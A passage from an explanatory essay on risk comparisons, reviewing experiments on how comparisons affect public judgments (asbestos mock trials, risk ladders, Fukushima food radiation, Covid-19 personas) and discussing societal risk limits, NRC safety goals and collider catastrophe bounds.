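2. Do both numbers use the same unit?
3. What choice is the comparison supposed to help with, and what are the two risks per journey, per job or per unit of whatever that choice provides?
4. Does the order stay the same in another reasonable unit?
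5. How much greater is the risk to the most exposed people than the average?

Morris found a comparison on an American government website that put the risk of death from motor vehicles at 13 times the risk from motorcycles. The comparison passes the second question because both figures are deaths per head of the whole population. It fails the third if the reader is deciding whether to buy a motorcycle, because most of that population never rides one. It also fails the fourth. In Britain, 340 motorcyclists died in 2024, about half the number of people killed in cars, but the Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain, annual report* gives motorcyclists the highest casualty rate per mile of any road users. The American figure is useful to an official who wants to know which vehicles are involved in most deaths, but a buyer who relied on it would choose the more dangerous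 vehicle.

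## Whether risk comparisons persuade people

Anyone who chooses a risk comparison, or the unit to express it in, is guessing how the audience will react. Cohen and Wilson expected comparisons with familiar dangers to calm people about reactors, while Covello, Sandman and Slovic warned plant managers that the wrong comparison would anger people living nearby. Since the late 1980s, researchers have tested such guesses, mostly by having people read an invented case and answer questions about it.

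Their results look contradictory unless we distinguish between liking a comparison, learning from it and changing one's mind because of it. A resident may be glad to hear that the emissions are less dangerous than lightning and still misjudge the risk by a factor of a hundred. Or she may understand the figures perfectly and still want the plant to close.

### Which comparisons people like

The five ranks in the manual for plant managers predict which comparisons an audience will find acceptable. To test this, Roth and colleagues asked four groups of people to judge 14 statements from the manual. Participants imagined that a friend managed the ethylene oxide plant and wanted advice about a talk to the townspeople. According to the ranks, they would prefer comparisons with a legal standard or with last year's emissions, and dislike the comparison with lightning, an unrelated risk. Their judgments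 were unrelated to the predicted order, and the lightning comparison did fairly well.

Slovic and colleagues doubted that this would hold in a real dispute. Unlike most speakers' comparisons, the unrelated-risk statement included an explanation that its only purpose was to give some perspective, and the imaginary town was calm. They expected such comparisons to do worse with more hostile audiences.

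Branden Johnson, who worked for New Jersey's environment department, tested that expectation in *Are Some Risk Comparisons More Effective Under Conflict?* (2003). He gave more than 200 residents either the original story or a new one, in which the plant was in their own town, its safety was in dispute and the manager was a stranger. Neither story produced the manual's order, even among people who said that the story made them angry, that they lived near industry or that they often worried about pollution. Over half of the ratings were positive, and individuals differed so much that no single ranking could have suited most of them.

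The manual's statements also differed in ways unrelated to comparison. Some promised to keep reducing the emissions, and Johnson (2003), in *Public Reactions to Risk Comparisons*, notes that people particularly liked these promises. A weak comparison could therefore have scored highly because of its accompanying promise. For his next experiment, Johnson (2004), in *Risk Comparisons, Conflict, and Risk Acceptability Claims*, revised the statements, cut their number to ten and asked 303 residents to rate them. On average, people still rated every comparison positively.

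Some of these residents saw an extra sentence after each comparison: "So our factory's risks should be acceptable to you." Adding it didn't lower the ratings, even though the manual had told managers not to draw that conclusion. People who never saw the sentence were just as likely to think that the manager was trying to get them to accept the risk. The manual was therefore right that audiences infer this claim even when nobody states it, but it seems to have overstated how much they mind.

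The claim may still have made residents less accepting of the plant's risk. Those who read it in the story about a dispute found the risk less acceptable than those who read the calm story. The calm story had neither the claim nor the dispute, so we can't tell which caused the difference.

In the same experiment, people liked the comparisons but were not clearly persuaded by them. Reading them did not significantly lower people's estimates of the plant's risk, but it did raise their estimates of its benefits, although risk comparisons contain no information about benefits. One explanation is that people judge an activity partly by their general feeling about it, so good news about one aspect improves their opinion of the others.

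Johnson also tested comparisons that people had asked for. Customers of two water companies read a mock report on their tap water, and some versions compared it with bottled water or with other companies' water. People wanted this information, and they thought better of their own water after seeing the figures for other companies. But they were no less worried about its safety, and their plans to buy bottled water did not change.

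### The asbestos jury

The clearest evidence that comparisons can persuade people comes from a mock trial that Slovic and colleagues ran with 117 people recruited through a newspaper advertisement. Each played a juror in a case against a company that had supplied asbestos insulation for a school. All of them read that three years at the school raised a pupil's lifetime risk of death by 0.23 in a million, which is about the risk of a 12-mile drive at King's College London's rate for driving.

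One group received only this background. A second also received the risk ladder that runs from smoking down to the school, with a statement from an expert for the company, who said he would have no concern about sending members of his own family there. A third read the same material and then a reply from an expert for the school. Jurors rated the risk from 1 (very low) to 7 (very high) and gave a verdict on whether the company had exposed people to an unreasonable risk.

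| What jurors had read | Jurors | Average risk rating | Guilty verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 30 | 3.53 | 54% |
| The same jurors, after seeing the ladder | 30 | 2.13 | 45% |
| Background, ladder and company's expert | 27 | 2.48 | 30% |
| All of this and the school's expert | 60 | 3.53 | 52% |

When nobody challenged the comparison, it lowered the risk rating by about a point and cut guilty verdicts from 54% to 30%. The drop in the rating is the more reliable result. There were roughly 16 guilty verdicts out of 30 without the comparison and 8 out of 27 with it, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 7 times in 100. Slovic and colleagues report the difference in verdicts as significant at the 5% level, presumably because they counted only differences in the direction they expected.

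The second row of the table suggests that jurors can judge a risk to be small without excusing the company. After the jurors in the first group had given their answers, the researchers showed them the ladder and asked again. Of the 30 jurors, 21 lowered their risk rating and none raised it, but only two switched from guilty to not guilty. They may have been reluctant to reverse a verdict they had just given. They also seem to have seen the ladder without the expert's statement, so the extra acquittals in the other group may be partly due to the expert saying he would send his own family to the school.

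The school's expert made several of the critics' objections to the acceptability argument. He said that an average reading could miss high exposures during repairs, that people should weigh a risk against its benefits and alternatives, and that the children had no choice. He offered no higher estimate of the risk and conceded that it might be very low, yet the average rating returned to 3.53. People's ratings of how "high" a risk is evidently reflect more than the chance of death, and may also reflect whether anybody should have to bear it.

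Jurors who saw only the company's side generally did not correct for what the ladder left out. Once someone pointed out the omission, the comparison lost its effect. This helps critics of the acceptability argument, because it suggests that people find the argument convincing mainly when they haven't heard the objections. It doesn't prove the objections right, since jurors can also be swayed by a bad argument if they hear it last.

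### Answering the critic in advance

Johnson (2002), in *Stability and Inoculation of Risk Comparisons' Effects Under Conflict*, repeated the trial with the same documents and found the same pattern, but much weaker. The comparison lowered ratings and guilty verdicts and the criticism raised them again, but most people's judgments didn't change. His participants, whose average age was 52, took a milder view of the company from the start than the original jurors, who came from a college town, so the comparison had less room to soften their judgments.

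In another version, the company's expert raised the likely objections himself and argued that they were wrong, irrelevant or unavoidable. The school's expert then had little or no effect. Johnson calls this inoculation, because hearing an objection with an answer seems to protect people from being persuaded by it later.

The technique is useful to a speaker whose critics are mistaken, but here it also worked against some valid objections. An average can hide high exposures during repairs, and accepting one risk doesn't commit anybody to accepting a smaller one. People who learned to dismiss these points were more resistant to criticism but also worse informed. Johnson advises officials to rebut a criticism only where they can do so accurately.

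In *Varying Risk Comparison Elements*, Johnson (2004) varied the comparison itself in a further version of the trial. The study asked 309 residents how large the risk was, whether the company was guilty and liable for future illness, whether the school should stay open, and whether to remove the asbestos for $3 million. Comparisons that covered several kinds of harm, such as injuries and illnesses as well as deaths, made people more negative about the asbestos than comparisons of deaths alone. Whether the deaths appeared in one unit or several made no difference.

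People's existing views were far more important. Their concern about asbestos and beliefs about carcinogens explained 33% of the variation in their answers. Adding everything about the comparison, as well as age, income and other personal details, raised this to only 36%.

This overstates the contrast, because concern about asbestos is nearly what Johnson was trying to predict. People who worry about asbestos will naturally call it hazardous. A page of text is also unlikely to influence people as much as opinions they have held for years. But one belief he measured, that any exposure to a carcinogen leads to cancer, shows why comparisons often fail. Some people hold this belief and so have no reason to accept the figure of 0.23 in a million. Telling them that the figure for peanut butter is 11 can't help.

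### Higher on the ladder

Many comparisons reach the public as a risk ladder, and both the numbers on the ladder and the way it is drawn can affect people. Sandman, Weinstein and Miller (1994), in *High Risk or Low*, asked New Jersey homeowners to imagine that a test had found a certain level of radon or asbestos in their homes. Everyone read a brochure with a ladder, which the researchers shifted so that the same level appeared a quarter of the way up for some readers and three-quarters of the way up for others.

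In both of their experiments, people felt more threatened when their level was higher on the page, and in one they were also more inclined to do something about it. It made no difference whether the brochure gave the asbestos level as 15 fibres per litre or as 450 fibres per cubic foot, which is roughly the same amount.

Whoever draws the ladder can therefore make a householder's reading look serious by ending the chart just above it, or modest by continuing the chart up to the exposure of asbestos miners. Both charts can be accurate, and readers are unlikely to notice that a choice was made.

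Dinzart (1997), in *How the Presence of a Risk Ladder, Time Interval Comparison*, a master's thesis at the US Air Force's graduate school, tested the effect of a risk ladder separately from the effect of the comparisons printed on it. He asked 112 Air Force employees to imagine that a test had found "fibronite" in their homes. This was an invented name for asbestos, so nobody could have an existing opinion of it. Half of the employees saw their imaginary reading on a ladder and half read the same information in sentences. Those with the ladder felt less threatened, scoring 14.8 on a scale from 4 to 23, against 16.9 for the others.

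Comparing the danger with smoking had no significant effect, and the average score rose slightly. In this experiment the picture was more reassuring than the comparison, perhaps because Dinzart had put the reading in the middle of the ladder, below several far worse ones. His participants were mostly educated men from a single employer, so the exact scores may not apply to other people.

Dinzart also describes an earlier study in which Neil Weinstein and colleagues tested a unit that speakers rarely use, the time between expected deaths. A lifetime risk of 1 in 100,000 in a town of 2,000 people means one expected death every 3,500 years. A risk of 1 in 1,000 in a city of 200,000 means one every four months. Adding these intervals made people feel safer in the town scenario but had no effect in the city scenario. The town interval is reassuring partly because the town is small, so a company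 could get an equally reassuring figure for a dangerous plant if few enough people lived near it.

A risk's position on a scale doesn't always affect how large people think it is. In 2020, researchers at Cambridge showed people a 12% risk of dying from Covid-19 on either a logarithmic scale, where equal steps multiply the risk, or an ordinary one. The 12% sits much higher on the logarithmic scale, but average ratings of the risk were almost the same, at 40 and 39 out of 100. Perhaps people rely on position when the number means nothing to them, as with fibres per litre, and less when it is a percentage. Most of the people the researchers interviewed disliked the logarithmic scale, and one complained that someone had manipulated the 12% to look higher.

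### Radioactive caesium in Japanese food

The largest of these experiments tested the comparison with natural background radiation. In December 2015, Murakami and colleagues surveyed 9,249 people in Fukushima, Tokyo and Osaka about the radioactive caesium still present in their food. Each person read one of 15 messages. The simplest gave only the yearly dose. Others added the cancer risk or the loss of life expectancy, or compared the dose with the legal limit, natural radiation, a return flight to New York, arsenic in rice or smoking.

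People then said whether they felt they understood the risk, thought it was large, trusted the information and accepted the risk. They also compared the risk with their yearly chance of dying in traffic, which was about 1,000 times higher.

The odds ratios in the next table compare the odds of each answer with the odds among people who saw only the dose. A ratio of 1 means the message made no difference. The last row instead compares people who trust the central government as a source of information with those who don't. Bold figures are statistically significant.

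| | Felt they understood | Estimated the risk correctly | Thought the risk large | Accepted the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural radiation | **2.25** | 1.06 | 1.01 | 1.16 |
| Legal limit | **2.12** | 0.93 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| No clear effects seen below 100 mSv | **2.94** | 0.86 | 0.98 | **1.23** |
| Doses in other prefectures | **2.02** | 0.81 | **1.38** | 0.99 |
| Cancer risk alone | **2.25** | 1.09 | 1.02 | **1.32** |
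| Loss of life expectancy alone | **1.93** | 1.06 | 1.15 | 1.04 |
| Cancer risk and smoking | **2.81** | **1.55** | 0.90 | 1.16 |
| Trust in government | **1.50** | **1.50** | **0.65** | **2.04** |

The comparison with natural radiation made people feel much better informed, but it did not make the risk seem smaller or help people estimate it. If half of those who saw only the dose accepted the risk, a ratio of 1.16 would mean that about 54% accepted it after reading about natural radiation, with a margin of error from 49% to 58%. The effect on acceptance was therefore small at best, although the natural dose was more than 1,000 times the dose from caesium. If the comparison doesn't reassure people when the gap is that wide, it probably won't when a reactor adds a tenth of the natural dose.

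Telling people the cancer risk without any comparison produced the same ratio of 2.25, so even the improvement in people's sense that they understood may not come from the comparison. Any extra sentence of explanation may make people feel better informed than the dose alone does.

Feeling informed can also be misleading. The statement that studies had seen no clear health effects below 100 mSv produced one of the largest increases in people's feeling that they understood the risk, and it slightly raised acceptance. Among people who regarded radiation as especially poorly understood, it quadrupled the odds of feeling that they understood the risk but reduced the odds of estimating it correctly by more than a quarter. The statement resembles Hansson's ostrich's fallacy because it can lead readers to infer that a risk is acceptable from the fact that it has not been detected.

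Murakami and colleagues favour the message that presented the cancer risk alongside a comparison with smoking, because it was the only one that helped people estimate the risk. It provoked no extra distrust, although the manual puts comparisons with smoking in its lowest rank. But the correct answer to the test question was also the lowest option, so people who chose it only because they felt reassured would have been counted as well informed.

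The table also makes so many comparisons that some could be significant by chance. It compares 14 messages with the simplest one on five measures besides felt understanding, which gives 70 results. Five were significant, and chance alone would produce three or four. The benefit of the smoking message is the most convincing of the five, but it still needs to be replicated. The rise in felt understanding is much less likely to be due to chance, because it appeared for all 14 messages.

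In the same survey, people who read that a year's exposure to caesium would shorten their lives by a few seconds did not find the risk any smaller or more acceptable than people who saw only the dose, a thousandth of a millisievert. Converting the dose to lost seconds apparently didn't make the risk sound more trivial.

### Examples of people at risk from Covid-19

Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, including Spiegelhalter, looked for a better way to explain to people their own chance of dying if they caught the virus, in *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* (2021). They interviewed members of the public and doctors, and surveyed 5,520 people in Britain in June and July 2020. They concluded that figures for other everyday risks were less helpful than "personas", short descriptions of imaginary people at different levels of risk from Covid-19.

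The evidence against comparing Covid-19 with everyday risks is limited and comes from interviews. Five of the six people asked about accidental injuries found the comparison irrelevant. Seven of eight thought a comparison with seasonal flu was useful, presumably because flu resembles Covid-19. The surveys tested the flu comparison but not one with car accidents, so the sample of 5,520 doesn't support the conclusion about everyday risks.

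The idea for personas also came from the interviews. When the researchers asked about high and low risks, people seldom gave numbers. They described someone, such as an old person or a healthy person.

A survey of 700 people then showed how strongly such descriptions affect judgment. Some participants read numbers that deliberately didn't fit the person described. They rated a 0.1% risk for an 85-year-old man with diabetes and a heart condition as higher than a 20% risk for a healthy man of 30. It was reasonable to trust what they knew about age and illness over a figure that made no sense. Still, when a vivid example accompanies a statistic, the audience may judge the example and ignore the statistic.

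The last survey, of 2,500 people, compared realistic designs that either showed the risk on a plain scale or added the risks of people of different ages or the risk from flu. After correcting for the number of tests, Freeman and colleagues found no significant difference between any of the designs they had planned to compare. Without the correction, the plain scale did slightly better than the scales with comparisons on a measure of how well the message communicated. The survey therefore gives weak support for adding either kind of comparison.

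The format of the number mattered much more. For risks of 1% and above, people who read frequencies such as "1 in 20" placed the risk about 30 points higher on a 100-point scale than people who read percentages such as "5%". Some of those who saw percentages may have simply marked 5% at 5 on the scale. To check this, the researchers gave another group 11 buttons instead, and the answers changed only for the highest risk. A speaker's choice of number format may therefore have a larger effect than the choice of which familiar danger to mention.

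Freeman and colleagues also asked respondents what such a tool should be for. They had meant it to inform people without steering them, but 63% of respondents leaned towards a tool that would change behaviour. Of these, 61% wanted it to make people more cautious by reminding them that they could infect others. Many people therefore disagree that officials should only inform, at least when one person's risk is also a risk to others.

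### Beliefs, trust and a reading from one's own house

Risk comparisons seem to do little to persuade people to accept a risk, but they can change how large people think it is. In the asbestos trial, a comparison that nobody challenged had a clear effect on this. The usual explanation for the weak effect on acceptance is that beliefs and trust matter more.

In the Japanese survey, people who trusted the central government had about twice the odds of accepting the risk as people who distrusted it. If half of those who distrusted the government accepted the caesium, about 67% of similar people who trusted it would have done so. People in Fukushima who had been evacuated had almost six times the odds of thinking the risk large as people in Osaka, although the dose from food was tiny in both places.

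Researchers can randomly assign the messages people receive, but they can't randomly assign who trusts the government or who is evacuated. People who trust the government may differ from others in many ways, and some may trust it because they were never very worried about radiation. The survey therefore doesn't show that people would accept the same amount of caesium if they trusted the government more. It does show that only 17% of the people officials were addressing named the central government as a source they trusted.

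Distrust can undermine even the comparisons that the manual ranks highest. In a study by Johnson and Caron Chess, which Johnson summarises, about half of the people living near factories doubted that the government would set pollution limits properly. Participants read about an industrial chemical in the source of their drinking water. They were very concerned in every version, and it made no difference whether the level in the source was just above or just below the legal standard, or whether treatment brought it just under the standard or down to half of it.

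Standards do reassure people in other settings. Dinzart describes a 1995 experiment by Baker in which a household's reading seemed less threatening when the ladder showed that it was below the level at which officials recommend action. The results may differ because in Baker's experiment nobody had put the contaminant there for profit and the householder decided what to do, though the experiments also differed in many other ways.

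Existing opinions are also less fixed than the asbestos trials suggest. *Conventional Wisdom on Risk Communication and Evidence from a Field Experiment* (Johnson and Fisher, 1989) describes a study of about 2,300 homes in New York State that used real radon readings. (This Johnson is F. Reed Johnson, an economist.) Most households received the radon level in their own living area with one of several brochures. The readings were generally low, and households' average rating of their radon risk fell from 4.2 to 3.4 on a ten-point scale. In the researchers' model, a household's earlier opinion had a weight of only about 0.3 in its later one. The true weight is probably somewhat higher, since people answer such questions a little differently each time, but many households clearly revised their views.

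People also became less worried about hazardous waste, although they had received no information about it. Their average rating of the risk fell from 4.3 to 3.6. This suggests that reassurance can extend to matters the information doesn't cover, just as the factory's benefits seemed greater to residents when they read about its risks.

The study didn't isolate the effect of risk comparisons, but it shows that no single message works best for every purpose. A brochure that avoided numbers and encouraged people to use their own judgment raised their scores on a radon quiz the most. Brochures with numbers brought people's sense of their risk closer to the scientific estimate. Brochures that told people what to do, along with the EPA's own brochure, reduced their desire for more information. An official who wants fewer calls from the public would therefore choose a different brochure from one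 who wants householders to judge their risk correctly.

### From the questionnaire to the public meeting

Most of these results come from people who had no personal stake in the imaginary hazard they read about. Many of Johnson's participants were volunteers from parent-teacher organisations and Scout groups. By contrast, people who attend a meeting about a chemical plant live nearby and are usually the ones most worried about it, and the speaker works for the company.

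The 22 people in Johnson's two focus groups sounded much more like the audience the manual describes. Without prompting, they objected to comparisons of industrial risks with smoking or driving. They were uneasy or hostile about comparisons that businesses and governments use to defend their own activities, because they felt they had no control over decisions about those activities. But they wanted comparisons that would help them make their own choices, such as whether to treat their water or test for radon.

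We can't tell why the same kinds of comparison did well in the questionnaires. In a group, one person's objection gives the others a reason to object. The focus groups were also discussing comparisons in general, while the questionnaires presented carefully written statements, some of which included caveats. The stories about furious audiences usually involve blunter comparisons, such as telling a crowded room that driving to the meeting was more dangerous than the factory.

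Some evidence counts against blaming hostility alone. The New Jersey residents who said that Johnson's story had angered them still didn't rank the comparisons as the manual predicted. But anger about a story is mild compared with anger at a neighbour's employer, and Johnson thinks that reactions to written and spoken comparisons deserve a separate study.

A plant manager has reason to be careful with risk comparisons even if the questionnaires are right and nobody at a public meeting takes offence. In the asbestos trial, the comparison worked until somebody criticised it. Any resident at the meeting can criticise the manager's comparison by pointing out that she chose to drive there but didn't choose to be exposed to his emissions.

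## Whether a small risk to each person is acceptable when all could die at once

Any pupils killed by the asbestos in the mock trial would have died one at a time. Other hazards would probably kill nobody for centuries and then kill everyone at once. Comparing each person's risk with the risk of driving doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of hazard.

Suppose that some hazard gives each of the world's 8 billion people a one-in-a-million chance of death every year. The expected number of deaths is:

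8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000 a year

If the hazard causes scattered accidents, it will kill between 7,800 and 8,200 people nearly every year. If it is a one-in-a-million annual chance that everybody dies at once, it will almost certainly kill nobody in any given year. Each person's risk is one micromort a year in both cases. The loss of life expectancy is also the same, about one day for a person exposed for life, according to TU Delft's *Safety Standards*.

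### Reasons to treat the two alike

Someone who dies in a catastrophe loses no more than someone who dies alone. If every life counts equally, a regulator should prevent as many expected deaths as her budget allows, and giving extra weight to large accidents will lead to more deaths.

Suppose someone can either remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that would kill 100 people, or prevent one road death for certain. The first choice saves 0.1 lives on average and the second saves one. If she weights accidents by the square of the number killed, the first choice scores 10 (0.001 × 100²) and the second scores 1, so she will choose the first and save a tenth as many people on average.

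This is a strong argument about accidents that kill dozens or hundreds of people, because the society around them survives.

### Reasons to treat extinction as worse

A disaster that killed half of humanity would reduce the population to roughly its mid-1970s level. The survivors could care for orphans, grow food and eventually rebuild. The deaths of the other 4 billion people would do a different kind of damage, because nobody would be left to do any of this.

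Extinction would also prevent all future generations from living. Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, made a rough estimate of their number. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, assumed that about 10 billion people could live on Earth at any time for another billion years, each for a century:

10¹⁰ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 10² years per life = 10¹⁷ lives

That is about ten million times the number of people alive today. Many philosophers deny that failing to create somebody harms them, and Kent concedes that it is hard to say who would bear this loss. But even someone who discounted future lives by 99.9% would have to multiply the loss from extinction by 10,000.

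The third difference is that people can learn only from accidents that leave survivors. If the estimate of 8,000 scattered deaths were ten times too low, 80,000 people would die in the first year and officials would notice. A tenfold underestimate of the extinction risk would not show in the years before the event, and nobody would survive the event to correct it.

A risk of everyone dying at once is shared equally, whereas scattered risks often fall on the same people, as the residents of Chester complained. That is one reason to prefer the shared risk, but it seems a weak one given that nobody would survive.

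### F-N curves and the Dutch line

Engineers describe societal risk, the chance that a single event kills many people, with an F-N curve. The horizontal axis gives a number of deaths, *N*, and the vertical axis gives *F*, the expected yearly frequency of events that kill *N* or more people. F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority proposed a similar curve as a limit for reactors in 1967, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, but he measured accidents by the radioactive iodine they released.

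A regulator can draw a limit on the same graph:

*F*(*N*) ≤ *C* / *N*^α

Here *C* sets the height of the line and α sets how steeply it falls. If α is 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people may happen a tenth as often, so the line allows the same expected deaths from large accidents as from small ones. The Dutch line for hazardous plants has a *C* of 0.001 and an α of 2, and starts at 10 deaths:

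| Deaths in one accident | Highest frequency allowed | Frequency × deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | once in 100,000 years | 0.0001 a year |
| 100 or more | once in 10 million years | 0.00001 a year |
| 1,000 or more | once in a billion years | 0.000001 a year |

Suppose a plant could have two accidents, each expected once in a million years, one killing 10 people and the other killing 100. Accidents that kill 10 or more people would be expected twice in a million years, which is well within the limit. Accidents that kill 100 or more would be expected once in a million years, which is ten times the limit. The plant therefore fails, even if it is very unlikely to kill any particular neighbour.

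TÜV Rheinland's *Societal risk criteria* points out that a limit that falls steeply as the number of deaths rises encourages companies to choose designs that can't kill large numbers of people. But it also finds that national limits differ by a factor of more than 100, and it questions the merits of the very strict Dutch one. British regulators consider an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if they expect it more than once in 5,000 years. The Dutch limit is 500 times stricter, at once in 2.5 million years.

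Nobody designed these lines for extinction, but extending them that far shows how much the limit depends on α. For 8 billion deaths, the Dutch formula gives a limit of about 1.6 × 10⁻²³ a year. With an α of 1 and the same limit for 10 deaths, the limit for 8 billion would be about 10⁻¹⁴ a year. The two results differ by a factor of 800 million, and we cannot tell from accident records which is right.

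### Fear of 10, 100 and 1,000 deaths

Supporters of a steep line often say that large accidents shock a nation in a way that scattered deaths don't. Galesic and Garcia-Retamero (2012), in *The Risks We Dread*, tested how fear changes with the number of deaths. In most of their nine experiments, they told randomly chosen groups that a disease, a factory accident or an earthquake would kill 10, 100 or 1,000 people, then asked participants to rate their fear from 0 to 10.

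Among 83 Spanish students who read about a disease in their town, the average fear rating rose by 1.4 points when the number of deaths increased from 10 to 100, but fell by 0.04 when it increased from 100 to 1,000. The scale still had room for higher ratings. In a separate test, people were clearly more upset about losing 1,000 euros than 100, so they weren't simply ignoring the extra zero.

Galesic and Garcia-Retamero suggest that people dread losing everyone they know, and few people are in regular contact with more than about 100 others. When they asked 86 Americans how many deaths would cause the greatest fear, the median answer was 100, while the respondents' median social circle was 77 people. But respondents with larger circles did not reliably give larger numbers, which counts against the idea that they were imagining losing their own friends.

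Some of the experiments were small. One had only 30 participants, so its rise of 1.6 points between 10 and 100 deaths could easily have been chance. The flat result above 100 deaths is more convincing because it appeared repeatedly. German students showed the same pattern for deaths in Germany, but the number of deaths made no significant difference to their fear of a disease in Egypt.

These ratings don't support a line that falls with the square of the number killed, at least above 100 deaths. They also don't show that 100 deaths are as bad as 1,000, because participants usually saw only one number, and almost anyone who saw both would say that 1,000 deaths were worse. The ratings don't match each person's own risk, which is ten times as high when a disease kills 1,000 people in a town of 100,000 as when it kills 100.

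### Reactors and meteorites

The best-known F-N curves appeared in the *Reactor Safety Study*, which the NRC published in October 1975. A team led by Norman Rasmussen, an MIT engineer, traced how failures of pumps, valves and operators could combine to melt a reactor's fuel. The team then multiplied the probabilities along each path and estimated how many people the escaping radiation would kill.

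The study's summary compared the risk from reactors with the risk from other disasters. It estimated that 100 American reactors would cause an accident killing 1,000 or more people about once in a million years, as often as meteorites would kill that many. This comparison was better than one with driving because reactor accidents and meteorites can both kill many people at once. But nobody chooses between a reactor and a meteorite, so the comparison gave no reason to accept reactors.

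The comparison also counted only people who would die soon after the accident. The study estimated that the worst accident it considered would cause about 3,300 early deaths and about 45,000 later deaths from cancer. A graph of early deaths therefore left out more than nine-tenths of the total.

The NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In 1978 the group praised the method but found that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its results. The group could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. It also criticised the summary because it described the study poorly and could easily be used to claim that reactors were acceptably safe.

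In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall estimate of accident risk reliable. About ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The accident began with a stuck valve and worsened because operators misread what was happening. The full study had identified small leaks and human error as important dangers, so its analysis of how accidents happen proved more useful than its famous risk comparison.

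Such graphs are still in use. *Societal fatality risk levels*, a Charles Sturt University teaching page, has American curves that put deaths from nuclear plants 1,000 times below deaths from dam failures. The page tells students not to worry about the confusing vertical scale, but that scale gives the frequencies, which the Lewis group had found so uncertain.

### Limits based on existing death rates

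After Three Mile Island, the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety called for numerical goals. In 1980 it proposed giving slightly more weight to large accidents by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2. An accident that killed 1,000 people would then count as much as about 4,000 separate deaths.

Chauncey Starr, who had compared voluntary and involuntary risks in 1969, proposed an upper limit equal to the risks of routine living, about 1 in 10,000 per person a year. He proposed a much lower target for designers, a hundredth of the smallest risk from natural hazards.

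The NRC adopted neither proposal. Its final policy, issued in 1986, sets two numerical objectives:

- For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents.
- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes of cancer.

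NRC staff have generally assumed that about 5 in 10,000 Americans die in accidents each year and about 2 in 1,000 die of cancer. The limits are therefore:

0.001 × 0.0005 = 0.0000005 a year, or half a micromort

0.001 × 0.002 = 0.000002 a year, or two micromorts

The first is 200 times stricter than Starr's upper limit. The NRC reasoned that people living near a plant would have no special cause for concern about such a small addition. But it also said that a larger addition would not necessarily be significant, so the policy didn't make 0.1% the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable risks. According to the NRC (1998), the commissioners told their staff four years later to use the goals to define "how safe is safe enough". The policy contains no such instruction.

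Existing death rates are an odd basis for a safety limit because the limit loosens when they rise. About 95,000 Americans died in accidents in 1986 and about 227,000 in 2022, largely because more people died of overdoses of drugs such as fentanyl. The death rate per person rose by roughly 70%. If the NRC recalculated its limit using the 2022 rate, it would allow reactors to pose roughly 70% more risk.

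The Dutch limit on individual risk has a steadier basis. Officials took the lowest natural death rate of any age group, about 1 in 10,000 a year for children between 10 and 14, and allowed a hazardous plant to add 1%:

0.01 × 0.0001 = 0.000001 a year, or one micromort

Basing the limit on the age group with the lowest death rate makes it strict for everybody else. But death rates can't show why the allowance should be 1% when the Americans chose 0.1%.

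Limits of this kind also don't account for how many people would die together. The NRC's advisory committee noted in 1985 that the cancer objective was "an individual risk goal", because it doesn't depend on the number of people affected. A reactor beside a village and one beside a city can both meet it. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of human extinction would just meet the Dutch individual limit, but it is more than 10¹⁶ times the limit set by the extended Dutch line for societal risk.

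The NRC recognised some of what its two objectives leave out. It warned that a severe accident could force people to evacuate, contaminate their property and destroy confidence in nuclear power. So it also proposed that a large release of radioactive material should happen less often than once in a million years of a reactor's operation.

### Cosmic rays and colliders

Some physicists have had to estimate the chance that an experiment would destroy the Earth. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State smashes gold nuclei together. In 1999 people feared that it might make a "killer strangelet", a clump of hypothetical matter that would convert the nuclei around it into more of the same matter until it had consumed the planet.

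Physicists had good theoretical reasons to think this impossible. They also argued from nature, as Piet Hut and Martin Rees had done in 1983 about another imagined disaster, a collapse of the vacuum of space. Cosmic rays have bombarded the Moon for 4.5 billion years, causing collisions like those in the machine. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, one would probably have destroyed the Moon. Its survival therefore limits the risk:

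risk from RHIC ≲ collisions at RHIC ÷ similar collisions on the Moon

The physicists used natural collisions only as evidence that the risk was small, so their argument, unlike the one from background radiation, doesn't depend on natural dangers being acceptable.

It is hard to decide which natural collisions are similar enough to those in a collider. A cosmic ray hits the Moon at great speed, so a strangelet made there would also move fast and might break up before doing any harm, whereas one made in a collider could be almost at rest. Wit Busza and colleagues, who wrote Brookhaven's report, therefore calculated several limits on the risk from the Moon's survival. Arnon Dar and colleagues at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, instead considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Any strangelets from those collisions would end up in new stars and destroy them,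 and astronomers would see the explosions.

The next table gives the limits for RHIC's planned ten years, multiplied by the 6 billion people then alive.

| Limit | Highest chance of catastrophe | Highest expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Busza, most favourable assumptions | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Dar, main result | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
| Dar, slow destruction of the Earth | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Busza, most cautious assumptions | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |

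These are upper limits and not estimates. The true risk could be zero, and according to accepted physics it is.

### Kent's objection

Dar and colleagues called their main result "a safe and stringent upper bound" and said that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Their limit of 2 × 10⁻⁸ for ten years is 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year. If the risk were as high as this limit allows, the expected number of catastrophes over 500 million years would be one, and the chance of the Earth being destroyed in that time would be about 63%.

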